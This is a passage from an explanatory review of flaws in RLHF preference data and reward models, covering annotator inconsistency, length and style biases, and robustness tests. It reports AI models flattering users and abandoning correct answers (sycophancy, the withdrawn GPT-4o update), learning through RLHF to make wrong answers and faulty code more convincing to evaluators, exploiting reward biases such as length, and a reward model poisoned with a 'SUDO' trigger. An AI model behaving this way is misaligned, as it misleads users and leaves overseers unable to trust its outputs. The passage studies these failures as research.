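Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that annotators may answer without having a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They may also form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording can produce a different answer.

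Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer: non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them; constructed preferences, which people form while answering; measurement artefacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the response; and genuine preferences. They argue that a person with a genuine preference should give the same answer when asked at another time, with different wording or with the responses in a different order. Preferences should also be consistent across different questions about the same value. If the answers change, collecting more of them or combining them in better ways may only teach a model noise.

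To test this, they looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, 20% of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings on prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17% differed by more than 30 points, while 71% were within 15 points of each other.

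These results show that some ratings are unstable, but not that most preferences are unreal. The researchers classified 57% of one group of PRISM cases as non-attitudes, but that group had only 44 cases, all chosen because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so an exchange of greetings was bound to count as a non-attitude.

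The data consists of ratings, whereas most preference training uses comparisons. Someone can be unsure whether to rate a response 60 or 80 and still be certain that it is better than another.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not random noise that would cancel out. But the consistent annotators are not necessarily more accurate. Anyone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will be consistent, and removing people whose scores vary more could also remove those who make finer distinctions. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

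The usual models already allow for uncertainty. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when preferences vary because people weigh several real considerations. They object when the answers depend on something the model should not learn, such as the order of the responses, or when there is no preference to estimate.

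*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers more direct evidence because it repeated actual comparisons. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had originally called one response "much better" and fell to 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though the sample is too small to be sure that these two rates really differ. Participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they were the people best placed to know what they wanted. Some of the inconsistency may reflect preferences that changed to ties, which counted as inconsistent. Still, the result suggests that some disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all had the same views.

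A forced choice can also produce disagreement between people who are happy with both responses. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, at least two of the three judges accepted the first response for 79 of the 107 prompts, the second for 80 and the third for 73. Support looked far less even when only one response could win each prompt: the first won 57, the second 36 and the third 14. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers broke ties, which are common with only three judges. The second response had fewer wins than the first even though participants accepted it more often overall (220 times against 212). The study did not train a reward model, so it does not show how an assistant would change if the labels recorded every response a judge accepted.

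### The annotator's state of mind

Annotators' preferences may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and are slow to move on to practical advice. A model trained on their choices would then learn to respond this way, particularly to people in distress.

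A small shift in annotators' choices could grow during training. If annotators make 20% of comparisons under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, support for that response rises by 3 points across the dataset, for example from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this creates a score gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to give either response, the optimal policy would give the comforting response 77% of the time.

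Adding more annotators would not remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions. Those shared conditions would also make the data less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which a group of $n$ people whose answers have correlation $\rho$ provides as much information as $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent people. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

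All these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the effect. The evidence that such work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot responses face similar conditions. The proposal makes five predictions that researchers could test:

- Annotators increasingly prefer comforting responses as they see more distressing material.
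- Affected models show the style most strongly when users describe trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different workforces differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models spend more of their response on validation before suggesting what to do.
- When a prompt is on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support.

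Outsiders can test the last four predictions by comparing public models, using the proposed audit's method for measuring the style. A positive result would not reveal the cause, though, since a company might have made its assistant comforting on purpose. The first prediction is more informative, but testing it requires companies' records of who judged what and when. Even with those records, annotators who see more distressing material may also be comparing different kinds of responses. A developer could separate the effects of distress from those of the responses by randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral work and then giving everyone the same comparisons.

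### Annotators who use chatbots

Annotators can also ask a chatbot instead of making the judgement themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, thousands of contractors were assessing users' prompts and chatbot responses and were not supposed to use AI. Neither the firings nor the number of contractors shows how common the practice is.

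Most estimates of chatbot use by crowd workers concern written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had experience collecting text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers, most commonly because of an AI-like style or unusually fast work. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use chatbots to write text. Researchers have tried warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, but a determined worker can get around all of these. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

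Chatbot use by annotators is harder to detect in comparisons than in written answers, because a choice of A or B has no writing style. It can even make the data look better. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people, so annotators who all consulted chatbots would probably show high agreement.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect annotators who copy a chatbot, even when they submit only choices and no written text. The developer asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, an annotator gains a point for matching another annotator's answer to the same question and loses one for matching that annotator's answer to a different question. Suppose that, on the questions where the chatbot chose A, honest annotators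 choose A 60% of the time and agree with each other 75% of the time. Their answers to different questions would match 52% of the time by chance, so an honest annotator averages 0.23 points. Someone who copies the chatbot answers A to every question in this group, which matches an honest annotator's answer 60% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier averages zero.

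The method worked well when the researchers added simulated cheaters to real datasets. It is less reliable against people who form their own view and then selectively mix in the chatbot's, or who use a different chatbot from the developer's. It also needs several people to answer the same questions, so it would be of little use on a dataset like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had only one annotator.

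AI assistance can bias labels even when annotators are allowed to use it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks did not make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models tested against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people who had worked alone. The criticisms in the study by Saunders and colleagues were more useful, probably because they pointed to specific flaws that annotators could check against the text.

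## Finding the biases that comparisons teach: length, confidence and flattery

Comparing annotators with one another can reveal careless ones, but not a bias that most of them share. Suppose that each annotator's verdict on a pair reflects the real difference in quality $q$, a shared liking for some superficial feature $b$, and an individual error $e_i$. The average verdict of $n$ annotators is then

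$$q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Individual errors cancel out with more annotators, but $b$ stays the same, and majority voting can increase its effect. If two responses are equally good, but a feature makes each annotator 56% likely to choose one of them, a majority of five will choose that response 61% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so 89% of the time.

Training then enlarges the bias, as it enlarges any majority. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, a feature that annotators prefer 56% of the time appears in 92% of the optimal policy's responses. That six-point departure from an even split is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated that a single feature shifted annotators' choices by up to about six points in Anthropic's early helpfulness data.

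### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced a preference for longer responses from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. The Stack Exchange data treated the answer with more votes as the better one. In RLCD, a model wrote a good reply and a deliberately bad one.

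| Dataset | How often the longer response wins | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last column by grouping responses of similar length and measuring how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT it had hardly risen, so the policy got higher scores almost entirely by writing more, although annotators had preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time.

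Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason for this growth by tracking the reward model's confidence in each comparison during training. For most comparisons, its confidence stayed close to zero. In most of the comparisons it learned easily, the longer response had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher. Length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so a small imbalance in the labels towards longer responses can dominate what the model learns.

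They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target of between 120 and 250 tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. This is a poor result for the reward models, but the judges may have favoured length too. Length also wasn't the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT, although these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula. Removing the KL penalty reduced that policy's win rate to 53%, so the penalty may have made it add description instead of padding.

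People sometimes have good reason to prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful information. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's ratings rose with length until responses became repetitive. But a reward model can learn to reward length even when it adds no useful information.

### Formatting and opening words

Reward models can also favour lists, bold type, exclamation marks and emojis. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared several models and found that their biases tended to follow their training data. One reward model favoured every pattern tested except emojis and exclamation marks, and its training data favoured the same patterns. Another, which scored several qualities of a response separately, was less biased overall but still strongly favoured bold type.

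There is less evidence about a response's opening words. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that annotators' early impressions affect their other judgements, but they did not test this. Reward models may have a similar weakness. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how words at the start of the input can shift a model's preference. A policy could easily exploit such a bias, because a favoured phrase like "Great question!" fits in front of almost any answer.

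### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told five models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", without showing these instructions to the annotators. One group of annotators marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

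| Tone | According to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which actually contained the most. The instructions had asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time for this. They earned £0.60 a pair, at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both responses for seven kinds of error.

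Overall ratings make the problem worse. A separate group rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and their scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. In an earlier experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Among the models tested, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than others of the same rated quality. This is only weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference, because the models also differed in base model and training data.

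### Changing one feature at a time

The experiment on tone did not keep the content fixed. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. To isolate a bias, a developer needs pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to make such pairs. To test for vagueness, the model first rewrites a response as a broad overview that touches on many points without explaining them. It then rewrites the overview to be concrete, explaining the most relevant point in more depth at about the same length. Both versions contain any quirks the rewriting model adds, which is a further advantage over comparing a rewrite with the original.

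The average difference between the two versions' scores measures the reward model's bias. With the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 in favour of the vague version means the reward model predicts that people will choose it 62% of the time. The developer can then show the same pairs to people. If they also choose the vague version 62% of the time, the bias came from the annotators, and if they choose it half the time, the bias came from another source.

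When rewriting responses is impractical, a developer can estimate the effects of their features from existing comparisons. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response annotators chose. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. This method is cheaper than rewriting but less reliable, because the effects of features that often occur together are hard to separate.

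### Sycophancy in people and reward models

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in five assistants released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2023. The assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it. When a user attributed John Donne's poem "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the real author went along with the mistake. One model's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

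To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one as fact. They compared responses that agreed with the user against responses that corrected the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time.

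Five crowd workers judged each pair that set an explained correction against a response agreeing with the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken belief. The agreeable responses were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to select each from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that people can reward sycophancy, but it does not measure how often they do so in ordinary annotation.

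During reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers instead generated up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score. The reward model gave higher scores to both agreement and truth, and the result depended on which responses were available.

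Studies also differ in what they mean by sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025) identify five main ways of measuring it and object that researchers have not checked whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. That omission matters more for praise and emotional support than for factual questions, where changing a right answer to a wrong one is a failure whatever the user thinks of it.

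### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those responses, and $m_0$ the same average over the responses that correct the user. Under the optimal policy, the share that agree changes by

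$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model never agrees with a particular false belief, $p$ is zero and training cannot change that. The formula also shows that agreement can increase even when corrections score better on average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeable responses score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3, for an average of 0.3. If half the starting model's responses agree with the user, training with $\beta = 2$ reduces that share to 45%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 85%, because a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation, which gives more weight to the few highest scores.

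Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeable responses and 64 corrections. The agreeable responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. As the number of responses to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

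Their mathematical analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data from the same annotators would not remove the problem. They also suggest that a person who writes a prompt and then judges the responses will favour agreement more than an independent annotator would, because the writer may share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, it is a reason to have different people write prompts and judge responses, and it makes ratings from an assistant's own users particularly risky.

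### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

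OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

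These ratings differ from paid annotators' comparisons. Users judge one response to their own question, usually before they know whether the advice was good. The episode isn't a clean test of what user ratings do, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also suggests that rewards can restrain sycophancy, since OpenAI says its main reward had done so.

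OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so it shared a bias with the new training reward and was not an independent check. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

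### Traits that base models already have

One objection to blaming comparisons for sycophancy is that base models show it too. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and earlier researchers disagreed about whether base models showed it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement by separating two kinds of behaviour. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants.

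In one test, researchers put a wrong claim, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and then how far the claim reduced it. A claim that reduces the lead by 2 changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3.

Such claims already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Later training preserved this pattern. Across ten comparisons between claims, the base model and the finished assistant agreed on which claim had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. But training made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives about two to twenty times larger. Finished assistants therefore often changed their answers less than base models did, even when a claim influenced them as much, which makes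 them harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

The other test challenged the model after it had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer. Finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. They gave in more often when the user named an alternative. They adopted a wrong answer 12% to 52% of the time when it came before the question, but 61% to 100% of the time when the user proposed it afterwards. Qwen2.5's assistant kept its firmly held answers most often, giving up about a quarter of them.

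These measurements show that deference to a claim in the prompt starts in pretraining, while giving in to an objection mostly comes later. They were made in 2026, but on small models from around 2024 that had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so they do not show how sycophantic today's strongest assistants are.

Even then, comparisons are not the only cause. In Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1, the version trained only on demonstrations gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every training stage, consistent with the rise in sycophancy after DPO in the later Olmo 3. The content of the training data seems to matter more than whether it consists of demonstrations or comparisons.

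### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training on human approval can also make errors harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they knew the right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

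The researchers trained one reading model on judgements of arguments from an earlier experiment, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors compare models. They had too little human data for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly wrote simple tests themselves. RLHF barely changed how often any of the models were correct, but evaluators approved their answers more often:

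| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF, though they tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

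When the original reading model was wrong, its argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more believable made-up evidence. After training, wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' tests. In one example, only the new program fooled the evaluator, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

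When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, not reinforcement learning in general, was the cause. The experiments used small models and short time limits, and the programming reward was designed to imitate how people check code, not trained on their comparisons. Still, a developer who relied on the same kind of evaluator would have recorded an improvement in all three cases.

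### What the remedies achieve

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of controlling length. The table gives the average number of tokens, followed by how often simulated annotators preferred the result to ordinary PPO:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward minus a length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72 (44%) |
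| Data balanced by length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Extra pairs with mismatched prompts | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Balancing the data means discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses win equally often. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where responses became better and shorter than the starting model's. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. The last method adds pairs in which a response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. It weakened the link between reward and length on all three datasets without making the reward model less accurate. No method worked everywhere, though some of the apparent losses may reflect the judges' own bias toward longer responses.

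Attempts to separate style from substance have had similarly uneven results. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a reward model that other researchers had retrained on data designed to remove several biases. The retrained model still favoured bold type and lists, and it favoured lists more strongly than before. A developer who corrects one bias therefore has to test for the others again.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simple correction for sycophancy. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, then had the Claude 2 reward model score the whole text. Selecting responses with these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting them with the ordinary scores, but left much room for improvement. For the hardest misconceptions, the best of 4,096 responses according to the ordinary reward model was sycophantic about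 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the example with charming responses and $\beta = 0.5$, it comes to 0.86 points. They have not tested this exact correction. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express through emphasis or omission, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

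Helping annotators find errors deals with the problem earlier, but the experiment on confident tone showed that access to a search engine is not enough. Giving annotators specific criticisms seems more useful, as Saunders and colleagues found with planted flaws. Changing the instructions has a smaller proven benefit. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who checked for particular errors before rating a response overall gave those errors more weight, but they still missed most of the factual ones.

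AI agents have recently become good at finding ways to fix model failures through training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several failures, including sycophancy, with little human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data for ten failures, again including sycophancy. The agents found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models more than four times as large. Anthropic, which supported the work, also compared the agents with human researchers on deception. The agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

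These results are stronger than those of any earlier remedy, but the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks could already measure. OpenAI's release tests for its GPT-4o update included no such measure of sycophancy.

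## Testing whether the learned preferences hold up

Tests for length bias or sycophancy only find problems that a developer already suspects. A broader check is to change the wording of a response, the kind of response or the amount of training, and see whether the reward model still favours the better answer. It can fail in three ways:

- The reward model reverses its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.
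- It misjudges responses unlike those in its training data.
- The policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores too highly.

A fixed set of test pairs can reveal errors that a reward model makes because of wording or unfamiliar responses, but exploitation of the model's errors appears only when a developer optimises responses against it.

### Changes of wording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They altered these pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Some imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. Others are specific to one subject, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both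 programs in a pair. The researchers tested ten of the top-scoring public reward models of December 2024 on the altered pairs.

Accuracy fell for large and small models alike, in many cases to worse than guessing. The clearest example is in RewardBench's maths problems, where every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the reward models' scores had partly depended on the format. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 alterations.

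Wu and colleagues did not tune the alterations to any model. But some alterations, such as shifting every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, are rare in practice, so the average drop does not measure the error rate in ordinary use. Paraphrases are a better guide. A reward model the team trained in the standard way lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on paraphrased chat pairs and 12 on paraphrased safety pairs.

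*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much higher failure rates, because its method searches for changes that cause failure. In the first test, a program calculates which words most affect the gap between the two responses' scores. GPT-4o then paraphrases those parts of both responses, and the process repeats up to 15 times or until the reward model's preference reverses. A second test adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. The table shows results on Anthropic's early harmlessness data. The last two columns cover only pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly.

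| Reward model | Correct before any change | Reversed by a paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Deliberately poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The 41% in the top row is the share of pairs for which an intensive search found a paraphrase that reversed the verdict, not the share of ordinary paraphrases that reverse it. The figure is still relevant to training, because optimizing a policy is also a search for text that scores well.

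Some of the changes may also have altered what a reader would prefer. A person who read the warning "This response may be harmful or misleading" might reasonably trust the response less. One paraphrase changed the tone of gentle advice about drinking, which now began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The same tests on questions about common misconceptions gave reversal rates of up to 99%, but those results are hard to interpret because three of the four reward models had scored the answer labelled as correct higher less than 30% of the time before any change. That is well below chance and suggests a problem with the test pairs.

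The poisoned model shows what a malicious supplier of labels could do. Its makers corrupted 10% of its training examples to make the word "SUDO" a trigger. Adding that word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the model's correct judgements on the harmlessness data. Without the trigger, it was the most accurate of the four models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the poisoning.

Preference training is not the only source of this sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested finished assistants on them. The most damaging typos and spacing changes lowered average scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These models were answering questions, not comparing responses, but a reward model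 starts out as a language model and probably inherits some of the same weakness.

### Repairs for sensitivity to wording

Wu and colleagues made a reward model less sensitive by training it on paraphrases. For a response $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \lambda\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the score close to the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and then on the altered ones:

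| Subject | Standard training | Training with the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs but raised it on the altered ones, except for safety, which the training data did not specifically cover. It also helped with alterations that have little to do with paraphrasing, which suggests that the reward model came to rely less on surface details in general. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the picks from the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of cases.

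*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a repair that leaves the reward model unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the model's internal activity as thousands of features, with only a few active at once. The altered inputs activated unusual features, so a program could learn to correct the score when these appeared. For the larger Skywork model, this restored 81% of the verdicts that added phrases had reversed, and 69% when the phrases were of a kind not used in training. It restored only 21% of the verdicts that paraphrases had reversed. A paraphrase changes many words slightly, so there is no single unusual feature to suppress.

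### Unfamiliar responses

A reward model may also fail because the responses are new to it. Many benchmarks detect this poorly because they reuse prompts that developers have already seen in other tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A smaller group of prompts has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

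Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published, for two models built for scoring or evaluating responses and two general assistants acting as judges:

| Subject | Skywork V2 (8 billion parameters) | LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
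| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Facts | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

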